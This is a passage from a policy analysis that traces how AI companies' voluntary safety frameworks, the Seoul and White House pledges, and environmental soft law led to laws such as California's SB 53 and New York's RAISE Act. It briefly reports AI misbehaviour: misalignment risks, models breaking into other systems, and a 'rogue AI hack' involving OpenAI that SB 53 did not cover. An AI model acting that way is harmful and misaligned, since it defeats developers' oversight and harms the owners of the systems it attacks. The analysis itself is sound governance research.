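| Company | Elements (of 9) | Missing elements |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft | 9 | None |
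| Amazon | 8 | Conditions for halting development |
| Magic | 7 | Conditions for halting deployment; full testing of capabilities |
| xAI | 6 | Conditions for halting development; full testing of capabilities; timing of tests |
| Naver | 5 | Capability thresholds; weight security; conditions for halting development; full testing of capabilities |
| Nvidia | 5 | Capability thresholds; conditions for halting deployment; full testing of capabilities; timing of tests |
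| Cohere | 4 | Capability thresholds; both halting conditions; full testing of capabilities; timing of tests |

"Full testing of capabilities" means testing a model in a way that does not underestimate what it can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have perfect scores partly because METR first drew up its list of common elements, in August 2024, by studying their frameworks. Those were the three frameworks that existed before the Seoul summit.

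The Seoul pledge committed companies to stop in extreme cases, but only 6 of the 12 frameworks contained conditions for halting both development and deployment. Those 6 companies are among 20 signatories, and 3 of them had a framework before they signed. The missing capability thresholds are less clearly a broken promise, since the pledge allows companies to define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimating risk.

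METR recorded whether each framework included an element, not how strong that element was. xAI received credit for thresholds that it "may utilize", while Meta wrote that it "will stop development". Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code, but not biological weapons, the most common concern in the others. METR's list also links to a Federation of American Scientists article that criticises frameworks for underspecified thresholds and insufficiently cautious safeguards. Grading strength would probably lower most of the scores.

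Eight companies appear in both METR's count and the study by Wang and colleagues, and none scored lower on the White House commitments than a company with fewer of the elements METR counted. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Meta have all nine elements and scored between 67% and 83%. Amazon has eight and scored 67%, Nvidia has five and scored 50%, and Cohere has four and scored 43%. Because the two pledges asked for different things, this pattern suggests that a company's size, resources and general attitude to safety explain more of its behaviour than either pledge does. It could also mean that large companies publish more.

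### How long a promise lasts

Companies can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. By December 2025 Anthropic had reached version 2.2, OpenAI version 2 and Google DeepMind version 3.0. Under the Seoul text, companies' approaches "may evolve" as long as the companies publicly explain the changes and their reasons.

Companies have both strengthened and loosened their policies through revisions. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model working against its developers' intentions) to the risks it tracks. The second version of OpenAI's policy no longer tracks persuasion, and it allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

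The most important revision came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic had been the first company to publish a framework, and two months before the revision METR had counted it as having conditions for halting both development and deployment. The commitment lasted 29 months from the first version of the policy and 21 months from Anthropic's signature in Seoul.

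Anthropic had promised in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it could not reduce, and that promise did not prevent it from revising its policy. This is strong evidence that a pledge can't keep a company's policy in place when the company changes its mind. It is harder to decide whether the revision broke the promise, because the Seoul text also lets approaches evolve.

The reason the commitment ended is less clear. A promise to pause is easy to keep while models are far from the thresholds and becomes harder as they get close, so companies may keep such promises only until they matter. Anthropic may also have decided that stopping alone would do little good. Duball describes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the loudest voice for pacing the development of frontier models in September 2026, and Amodei said after the White House meeting that "we all need to work together". This is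 consistent with a preference for slowing down jointly, but it doesn't show that this preference led to the change in February.

The revision also makes earlier scores out of date. A researcher who used METR's December 2025 count in spring 2026 would have credited Anthropic with a commitment it had dropped. Researchers should therefore save each version of a framework and record when each promise was added or removed. They could then compare how long promises last at companies that did and did not sign a pledge, or before and after a competitor drops the same promise.

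### The White House accord of September 2026

The accord covers companies that train and deploy the most capable models. The "super intelligence" in its name is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, so the promises apply to today's models. Mascellino describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
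- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the White House's AI task force in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed on. It names SpaceX as a party, whereas the September reports name xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The last two columns of the table give possible ways to distinguish the accord's effects from changes that were already happening.

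| Deadline | Promise | Evidence of an effect | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | A new team with authority to order fixes | An existing safety team with a new name |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A first contract to audit the company's controls, signed after September 29 | A contract with a firm that already tests the company's models |
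| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | Specific controls with dates, absent from earlier documents | A summary of the existing safety framework |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Standards stricter than the company's framework of September 2026 | Standards that repeat the framework |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | A committee that did not exist before the accord | A meeting of an existing committee |

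Companies started from different baselines. OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee in 2024, so a committee meeting in January would be weak evidence that the accord changed OpenAI's policy, and better evidence of change at a company that had no such committee. Nvidia and the five companies on METR's list that signed the accord as developers with frameworks all already described some form of internal or external oversight in December 2025. Hiring an auditor to examine the controls themselves is probably the largest change the accord asks for.

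Microsoft and Amazon have safety frameworks and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but they did not sign the accord. If they also hire auditors by early 2027, industry-wide pressure from recent incidents or expected legislation is a more likely cause than the accord. If only the six signatories hire auditors, and do so close to the deadline, the pattern would resemble the burst of publications before the Paris summit.

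Outsiders may learn little beyond whether an auditor exists. Stan reports that the companies have no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and Mascellino writes that the auditors report to the board committee but does not mention publication. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be more precise and publicly verifiable. The December deadlines make the promises more precise but do little to help the public verify them.

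The number of reported security incidents would be a poor measure of whether companies kept their promise to ensure that their models do not break into other systems, because better monitoring could lead them to find and report more cases. The time between an incident and its discovery would be a better measure, since effective controls should shorten it, but companies would have to disclose both dates.

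### The Dumfries House Principles

The principles of December 2026 are much broader. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists them. They describe AI as an essential engine of human progress and call for prudence at the frontier, accountable power, and human accountability where the stakes are highest. Under the principles, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, serve people and the environment, and expand fulfilling work and education, and its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. The principles apply to both the physical and digital worlds.

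Most of these principles are too general to test. A company can do almost anything without contradicting a belief in progress and prudence. But each principle also has "practical implications", some of which are more specific. Under the accountability principle, according to Thesis9, anyone should have the chance to appeal to a person if AI helps make a high-stakes decision about them, for example in health care, education, security or the courts. The text also calls for protecting children and vulnerable adults from manipulation by AI.

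The right of appeal is the best test. A researcher could save the participating companies' usage policies from December 3, 2026, and check whether any company later requires hospitals, courts or schools using its models to offer a human appeal. The search should focus on places where no law already requires one. Laws in the EU and Colorado provide for human review of some automated decisions, so a change limited to those places would more likely be compliance with the law.

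It is also unclear which companies committed to the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation refers only to contributors and participants, and also names Amazon among them. A participant may have attended the discussions without promising anything. Until there is a definite list, researchers can't tell which companies made the pledge, and a company that ignores the principles can say it never signed them.

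## From voluntary safety frameworks to state law and the EU code

California was the first US state to turn AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks into a legal duty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025. In the law's opening findings, legislators wrote that major developers had "voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks" as a best practice (*California SB 53*, 2025). They added that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, so reporting had to become mandatory.

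This is strong evidence that the legislators knew about the companies' frameworks and built on them. It is weaker evidence that the Seoul commitments of May 2024 influenced the law, because the findings mention no pledge or declaration. The only outside text they mention is the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which a group of experts wrote for Newsom.

### The statute beside the Seoul commitments

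SB 53 covers developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The duty to comply matters most, because the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a company breaks its own framework. Each company decides what to promise, but it must explain its approach to ten subjects.

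| Subject in SB 53 | Seoul commitments | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| National and international standards, and industry best practice | Take account of best practice and international standards | Little |
| Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Thresholds for intolerable risk | Seoul lets companies define thresholds in other ways |
| Measures to reduce risk | Measures that keep risks below the thresholds | SB 53 does not require the measures to succeed |
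| Reviewing risks before deployment or extensive internal use | No development or deployment if the company can't keep risks below the thresholds | A review replaces the promise to stop |
| Third-party assessment | Explain how outsiders take part, if at all | Little |
| Updating the framework | Approaches may evolve, with a public explanation | SB 53 requires a yearly review, and a published justification within 30 days of a material change |
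| Security of unreleased model weights | Security of unreleased model weights | Little |
| Responding to critical safety incidents | No equivalent | New in SB 53 |
| Internal governance | Internal accountability, with assigned roles | Little |
| Risks from a company's internal use of its models | Risk assessment throughout a model's life | SB 53 treats internal use as a separate subject |

Seven of the ten subjects have a fairly close counterpart in the Seoul text. But the companies' own frameworks cover most of the same subjects, so the statute matches them about as well as it matches the Seoul text. The statute does not include the Seoul text's most distinctive promise, which is not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are intolerable.

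In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model publicly because it could find security flaws, and gave it only to selected organisations. CSIS considers this consistent with the Seoul promise, but points out that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to restrict access.

SB 53's wording does not single out the Seoul commitments as a source either. Both texts contain the phrase "unreleased model weights", but so do the White House commitments of 2023. The OECD's influence is much easier to see. If we ignore punctuation, SB 53's definition of an AI model shares nine consecutive words with the OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system ("from the input it receives how to generate outputs"). The EU AI Act contains the same nine words, so California's drafters could have taken them from either text.

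### The vetoed bill and the expert report

California's attempt to regulate the most capable AI models began in February 2024, three months before companies signed the Seoul commitments, when State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a model and to be able to shut the model down. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, required outside audits, and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

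Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted rules with a stronger empirical basis.

He then requested a report from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment (a US think tank) and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The report, published in June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would disclose how they manage risk and outsiders would check. The experts compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about lung cancer, and argued that governments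 need access to what companies know about their own products. They also recommended incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation, since developers alone can't fully understand the risks of their models.

### How the drafts of SB 53 changed

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he added transparency rules for the largest AI companies. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits the expert report for the new provisions.

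Two staff analyses from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, both titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), document the bill from there. The first accompanied a hearing on July 16, and the second is from September 11, after Wiener had narrowed the bill.

| | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, July 8, 2025 | SB 53 after the July hearing | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Mandatory | Describe any use of third parties | Mandatory every year from 2030 | Describe any use of third parties |
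| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No rule | Disclose whether a shutdown is possible | No rule |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned | Explain the decision | Explain the decision | Describe how risk reviews affect the decision |
| Minimum revenue for the main duties | None, but the model had to cost over $100 million | None | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat offences | Unspecified | $10 million | $1 million |

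The committee based its case for audits partly on the expert report and partly on New York, whose legislature had just passed a bill requiring them. Critics had argued that there were too few qualified AI auditors. The committee answered that a legal requirement would help create the market, and gave auditors until 2030 to prepare. Seven weeks after the hearing, the bill no longer required audits. According to the September analysis, the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the technology industry's lobbying weakened the bill.

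Neither explanation identifies who asked Wiener to remove the audits. The September analysis quotes a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, but in the quoted passages the groups object to other provisions, such as the penalties and the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. Earlier letters, including one the three groups sent on July 12, might show who did.

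These cuts do not fit the idea, which Lake tested on the EU AI Act, that legal drafting removes whatever a regulator can't enforce. A court could easily tell whether a company had hired an auditor. The version that became law instead has companies describe their "approach" to third parties in a framework, and a court would find it much harder to judge whether that description is adequate.

### Company supporters and company documents

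Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Labour unions and AI safety groups supported it, as did the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Asilomar principles eight years earlier. Anthropic was the only frontier model developer among the registered supporters. Opponents included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies.

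Anthropic wrote to the committee that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches, and warned that without a law, competition might push developers to weaken their safety programmes. The letter is direct evidence of reverse influence, from companies to a statute. Anthropic also stood to benefit, since a law based on its existing practice would cost it less than a rival with no framework.

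The July analysis contains even more specific evidence. Committee staff quoted documents in which Google and OpenAI reported that their models were approaching thresholds the companies had set, for cyberattacks in Google's case and biological threats in OpenAI's. The staff called such thresholds "ubiquitous" among developers and recorded that Wiener had therefore agreed to require companies to disclose theirs. In process tracing, this is close to a smoking gun, because a dated document from people involved in the drafting links a company practice to a particular duty. Staff found the quotations in the expert report, so the practice reached the bill through the experts.

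They also credited Anthropic with the idea of a revenue threshold. The company published a proposal for transparency rules on July 7, and nine days later the committee added the proposal's $100 million threshold to the bill. Wiener later raised it to $500 million.

The July draft contained some evidence of a link to a pledge, a finding that developers had "already voluntarily committed" to creating safety protocols and releasing the results of risk assessments. A reader would probably take that as a reference to promises such as those made in Seoul or at the White House. In the final version, developers had "voluntarily established" a practice. We don't know why the drafters changed the phrase, but they may have wanted to be accurate, since six of the 20 Seoul signatories had published nothing.

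The name of the required document also changed. The July draft used "safety and security protocol", the term from the vetoed SB 1047, while the final law uses "frontier AI framework". Meta had published its own policy, titled "Frontier AI Framework", that February. The new term is closer to the companies' vocabulary than to SB 1047's, though it is plain enough that the drafters could easily have arrived at it independently.

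### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, passed the legislature in June 2025, before SB 53 became a transparency bill. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it that July, the act would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks. It also required outside audits and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

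Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after California had enacted SB 53. The final text is much closer to SB 53 than earlier versions were. It uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and it drops the limits on release, the mandatory audits and the whistleblower protections. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), the fines are now $1 million and $3 million. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the act as harmonising directly with the California law.

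The two states therefore influenced each other's bills. New York's first version helped persuade the California committee to add audits in July 2025. California's final version dropped the audits and became the model for New York's final version. A researcher who compared only the two enacted laws would see that New York copied California but miss California's earlier borrowing from New York.

The two states still differ on the deadline for reporting incidents. New York kept 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 1047 also set a 72-hour deadline, but that deadline is common for reporting data breaches and cyberattacks, so it is weak evidence that New York borrowed from the vetoed bill.

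Illinois approved a third law, SB 315, in 2026. Its provisions on incident reports and catastrophic risk closely resemble those in California's SB 53, but it also requires outside evaluation, a provision that California and New York had removed. Evaluators must report any violations they find and face penalties if they fail to meet their own duties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, credits SB 53 with inspiring both the New York and Illinois laws.

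### The EU Code of Practice

The EU created similar duties by a different route. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. The code is therefore soft law with a legal function, like the NIST profile in the Texas act.

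The EU code's safety and security chapter asks signatories to adopt a framework, decide in advance which risks they will accept, protect model weights and report to the EU's AI Office. It covers more models and risks than the US laws do. The AI Act's main duties start at 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the US threshold, and the AI Office can also designate smaller models. Companies have to consider risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation, as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Signatories have two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a major security breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other damage to people's health or fundamental rights, to property or to the environment.

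Article 56 of the Act required the code to take "international approaches" into account, which gave its drafters a reason to consult texts such as the Seoul commitments. The companies' frameworks were also available to them. CSIS describes a 2025 study by University of Oxford researchers that compared several of these frameworks with the code and found a great deal of agreement. This suggests that the drafters could have found many of the measures in existing practice, though it can't show that they did.

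The most contested provision was again outside evaluation. Industry representatives argued that it went beyond the Act. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the code's working group on reducing risk, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final code requires companies to use outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find suitable experts.

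### The comparison of nine frameworks

A 2026 CSIS study compared nine texts: six state bills, the EU code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's July 2025 proposal. Under all nine, developers must adopt a safety framework, publish it (often with parts removed), assess their models' risks, and take measures to reduce those risks. All except Anthropic's proposal also require security measures, such as protecting model weights.

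Other provisions appeared in fewer bills. SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, often called a kill switch, appears in none of the later bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. The table shows the status of the six state bills in June 2026, when the study ended.

| Bill | Outside evaluation | Outcome by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Mandatory | Vetoed |
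| California SB 53 | Optional | Law |
| New York RAISE Act | Optional in the final version | Law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mandatory | Approved |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Mandatory | Pending |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Optional | Pending |

CSIS's conclusion that bills mirroring industry practice passed while stricter ones failed rests on few cases. Only one of the six bills had failed, and Newsom's veto message gave reasons other than strictness. Illinois approved a bill with mandatory evaluation. The better evidence is that California and New York both removed strict provisions from their bills before enactment. That supports the narrower claim that industry opposition weakened two laws, but does not show that legislators can only pass what companies already do.

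CSIS explains the similarities as "coevolution". The same companies, researchers and advocacy groups took part in several of the processes between late 2023 and 2025. Bengio supported SB 1047 before he worked on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice chair of the code's working group on transparency and a co-author of the California expert report. Texts that the same people helped write can agree even if none was copied from another.

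The threshold of 10^26 calculations is easier to trace because a precise number is unlikely to recur by chance. CSIS traces it to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. SB 1047, SB 53 and the final RAISE Act all use it, but the Seoul commitments contain no such figure. President Trump has since revoked the order, but California law still uses the threshold.

### Pledge or practice?

Most of the evidence suggests that the statute's content came from the companies' own practice rather than from the Seoul text. Company frameworks already existed when Wiener introduced SB 1047, and he proposed to require safety protocols three months before any company signed the Seoul text. The committee's documents link particular provisions to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The statute also lacks the Seoul text's most distinctive promise.

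The pledge and company practice overlap as sources, however. CSIS thinks the Seoul text probably came out of negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the summit. If so, the pledge partly summarized what the leading developers were already willing to do.

The Seoul commitments may still have helped SB 53 pass by leading more companies to adopt safety frameworks. Only three of the signatories had frameworks before the summit, but METR counted twelve by March 2025, six months before Newsom signed the law. If the number had stayed at three, legislators could hardly have described frameworks as an "industry best practice", and companies without one would have had more reason to oppose the bill. Neither a citation search nor a text comparison would detect this kind of influence, because the pledge could have had it without adding any wording to the law.

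The Seoul pledge probably was not essential, though. SB 1047 passed both houses of the Legislature in 2024, months before most of the frameworks appeared. Without the pledge, California would probably still have tried to regulate these models, and the expert report would still have recommended disclosure. Its most plausible effect was to make the 2025 bill, SB 53, easier to pass. Interviews with legislators who supported SB 53 could test this, particularly if some had opposed SB 1047.

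### How the law changes the frameworks

Once a law requires safety frameworks, it can in turn change company policy. A company covered by SB 53 must add any of the ten required subjects that its framework lacks.

Under the law, a company can abandon a promise to pause development, as Anthropic did in February 2026, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Until it makes the change, the state can penalise it for breaking the promise.

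This could lead companies to promise less, because the state can hold a company to a statement that it "will" stop development at a certain threshold but can enforce little if the company writes that it "may" stop. Companies can also separate their legal and voluntary promises, as Anthropic did in December 2025 when it published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" for the California law and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Researchers who study a revision therefore need to check which document the company changed.

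Comparing companies' safety frameworks from before and after January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, could show whether the law has strengthened them or made them more cautious. Researchers could grade how firmly each version commits to METR's nine elements. Companies below the law's thresholds would serve as a control group, although they are smaller and their frameworks may change for other reasons.

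### The first year of SB 53

There is little public evidence about enforcement so far. Ziosi and colleagues published their study a year after the law passed, and its summary focuses on choices California still has to make, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They recommend strengthening the state's capacity to evaluate models and ensuring that serious incidents reach the government. The study is not an outside evaluation, because Cuéllar, who co-led the expert report, co-wrote it.

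California's SB 53 makes its own enforcement hard to study. Companies' incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, does not have to publish its first summary until January 1, 2027, and that summary will be anonymized and aggregated. According to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the state has no systematic way to check compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

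The law also failed to cover one of the first serious incidents after it took effect. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that a hack involving OpenAI fell outside the law, and that Wiener considers this a mistake. The drafting history suggests a reason, since the July 2025 version counted a loss of control as a critical incident if it damaged property, but the final version requires death or bodily injury. A model that breaks into a computer system without hurting anyone would usually not meet this part of the definition.

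The law may also cover few companies. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which as of May 2026 listed only three models above 10^26 calculations, from OpenAI and xAI. The true number could be higher, because companies do not always disclose how much computing power they use. But a duty that applied to only two companies would affect conduct much less than one might expect from the number of published frameworks.

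New York has only begun to prepare for enforcement. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the responsible office made its first full-time hire in September. The office opened a registration portal in November, and *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law. Large developers must register by January 1, 2027, when the act takes effect.

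After the incidents of 2026, both governors considered measures that their states had earlier rejected. Hochul said New York could require a kill switch. In November Newsom's administration published recommendations for mandatory state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and limit AI systems that design their own successors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) contrasts these recommendations with the voluntary approach in Washington. Newsom had already signed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

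These recommendations are not yet law. If the Legislature adopts them, their source will be much clearer than SB 53's, because companies' frameworks do not give a government the power to shut down their models. Adoption would also weaken CSIS's conclusion that the kill switch had lost support, which was accurate in June 2026 but came before the incidents had their full effect on the debate.

### Federal attempts to override state law

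Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in 2025 and dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended a federal law that would override some state rules.

The most detailed proposal that CSIS describes is a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. It would impose duties similar to those in the state laws and block state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress passed it, a researcher who counted only state laws would conclude that the voluntary frameworks had lost influence, even though the practice would have become mandatory nationwide.

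SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if its standards are at least as strict as California's. A company may then follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules, but it violates California law if it fails to meet the document's standards. A nonbinding federal guideline could therefore become enforceable in California without a vote in Congress or the state Legislature.

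## Environmental declarations and voluntary programmes

The oldest AI declarations date from 2017, so it is too early to know what effects most of them will have. Environmental policy has a longer record. Some nonbinding texts from the 1980s and 1990s became treaties, so we can follow codification from beginning to end. In the same period, chemical companies joined voluntary programmes, and economists have since measured how much those companies polluted.

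### From a pesticide code to the Rotterdam Convention

The United Nations' environment programme and its food and agriculture organisation explain in their introduction to the treaty that, as trade in chemicals grew, countries that could not monitor their imports were especially vulnerable to dangerous products (UNEP and FAO, 2019). Both organisations began with voluntary texts on exchanging information.

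| Date | Step | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | FAO launches its code of conduct on pesticides | No |
| 1987 | UNEP issues the London Guidelines on trade in chemicals | No |
| 1989 | Both texts gain a "prior informed consent" procedure | No |
| 1992 | FAO and UNEP start running the procedure jointly | No |
| September 1998 | Governments adopt the Rotterdam Convention | Not yet |
| February 24, 2004 | The convention enters into force | Yes, for countries that have joined |
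| February 24, 2006 | The voluntary procedure ends | Replaced by the treaty |

Under the consent procedure, governments report chemicals that they have banned or severely restricted. Other governments receive information about the risks and decide whether to accept imports, and the organisations pass these decisions on to exporting countries. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Rotterdam Convention*, policymakers added the procedure to both texts in 1989.

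Governments agreed on the text of the Rotterdam Convention 13 years after the first code, and the treaty became binding more than five years later. Sources differ on when the voluntary system ended. FAO writes that the original procedure operated until September 1998, while the Convention's website gives 2006 as the end date. Both can be right, because governments used an interim version, adapted to the treaty's rules but still voluntary, while they waited for enough countries to ratify.

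The evidence that the FAO pesticide code influenced later law is much stronger than the evidence for any AI declaration. Hough describes the Rotterdam Convention as giving binding force to Article 9 of the code. BVL, the German pesticide regulator, notes in its *International Code of Conduct on Pesticide Management* that the treaty made the code's provisions on consent superfluous. A comparison of the wording should therefore use the 1989 version of the code rather than the current 2013 version.

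Governments might have agreed on a chemicals treaty even without the voluntary procedure. In March 1989 they had already adopted the Basel Convention, a binding treaty that requires an importing country's consent to shipments of hazardous waste. Negotiators could have extended that idea to chemicals. But the voluntary procedure gave them a tested system with staff, forms and a list of chemicals, so it probably shaped the treaty's details and may have made agreement easier.

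This history also bears on the argument that soft law delays binding law. Environment Canada attributes the move to a treaty to a recognised need for mandatory controls. The voluntary system had not satisfied the demand for binding law, although we can't tell whether it delayed the treaty.

### Principle 10 and access to information

Governments adopted the Rio Declaration, a nonbinding list of 27 principles, at the UN's environment conference in June 1992. Under Principle 10, people should have access to environmental information held by public authorities, a chance to take part in decisions, and access to courts and administrative proceedings.

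In Europe, Principle 10 led first to a set of nonbinding guidelines, which European ministers endorsed in Sofia in 1995. It then became the Aarhus Convention, which governments adopted in June 1998 and which entered into force in October 2001. The convention's preamble cites Principle 10, and its three main groups of duties correspond to the principle's three parts.

Before Principle 10, a 1990 directive required the European Community's member states to give people environmental information on request. European law is therefore a common source for the first part of the principle, and the Rio Declaration's contribution is easier to see in the parts on participation and courts.

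Latin America and the Caribbean took much longer to reach a treaty. In 2012, on the twentieth anniversary of the Rio conference, ten countries declared that they would work towards a regional agreement on Principle 10. Governments adopted the result, the Escazú Agreement, in March 2018, and it entered into force in April 2021, almost 29 years after the Rio Declaration. Its article on protecting people who defend the environment has no counterpart in Principle 10. A researcher checking in 2010 would have found that the principle had led to a treaty in one region and nothing comparable in the other.

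### Principle 15 and precaution

Under Principle 15, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". The principle spread mostly through national laws and court rulings.

The Rio Declaration's precautionary principle nearly repeats a sentence that European ministers used at a meeting in Bergen, Norway, in May 1990, but adds the word "cost-effective". That word helps to identify which text later drafters used. Canada's Environmental Protection Act of 1999 contains it, so the drafters almost certainly worked from the Rio version or a text derived from it. In 2001, however, Canada's Supreme Court quoted the Bergen sentence when it upheld a town's restrictions on pesticides, so not every Canadian use of the principle can be credited to Rio.

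Courts can also make a principle binding where legislators have not written it into a statute. In 1996 India's Supreme Court held that the precautionary principle was part of the country's environmental law, relying on the constitution and existing statutes as well as international texts. The clearest case of codification is in the international regulations on deep-seabed mining, which require states to apply a precautionary approach "as reflected in Principle 15" of the Rio Declaration. In a 2011 advisory opinion, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea concluded that this reference had turned a nonbinding statement into an obligation. The Texas clause that refers to NIST's voluntary profile uses a similar technique.

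### What the successful texts had in common

The Rotterdam path had four advantages:

- FAO and UNEP provided permanent staff;
- governments regularly reported their decisions;
- the voluntary procedure worked as a pilot for the treaty;
- enough governments wanted a treaty to negotiate one.

Aarhus and Escazú had only some of these. The UN's regional commissions provided staff for both, and in each region a group of governments wanted binding rules. Aarhus had a partial pilot in the 1990 directive, but Escazú had nothing similar. The precautionary principle spread without a secretariat of its own, probably because a judge or legislator can adopt a principle without waiting for other countries.

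At the Rio conference, some governments wanted a treaty on forests, but others objected, and the conference adopted the nonbinding Forest Principles instead. A permanent UN forum has worked on forests since 2000, with its own secretariat and voluntary national reports, but there is still no global forest treaty. This suggests that staff and reporting are not enough to produce a treaty when important governments don't want to be bound, although one failure is little evidence.

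### Comparative research on soft and binding law

The best-known comparison of soft law and binding treaties covers North Sea pollution, cross-border air pollution and fishing subsidies. Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006), in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, found that governments agree on ambitious norms more easily in soft law than in binding treaties. The usual explanation is that soft law avoids ratification by parliaments and seems to carry few consequences if ignored. Skjærseth and colleagues give more weight to its flexibility, which, for example, allows a small group of willing countries to go ahead.

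They also found that ambitious soft law can put pressure on reluctant governments in later treaty negotiations, particularly when the issue is politically prominent and governments roughly agree about the risks. Binding law was generally implemented better, partly because governments prepare it more carefully. But part of the advantage came from verification and review, which nonbinding agreements can also include.

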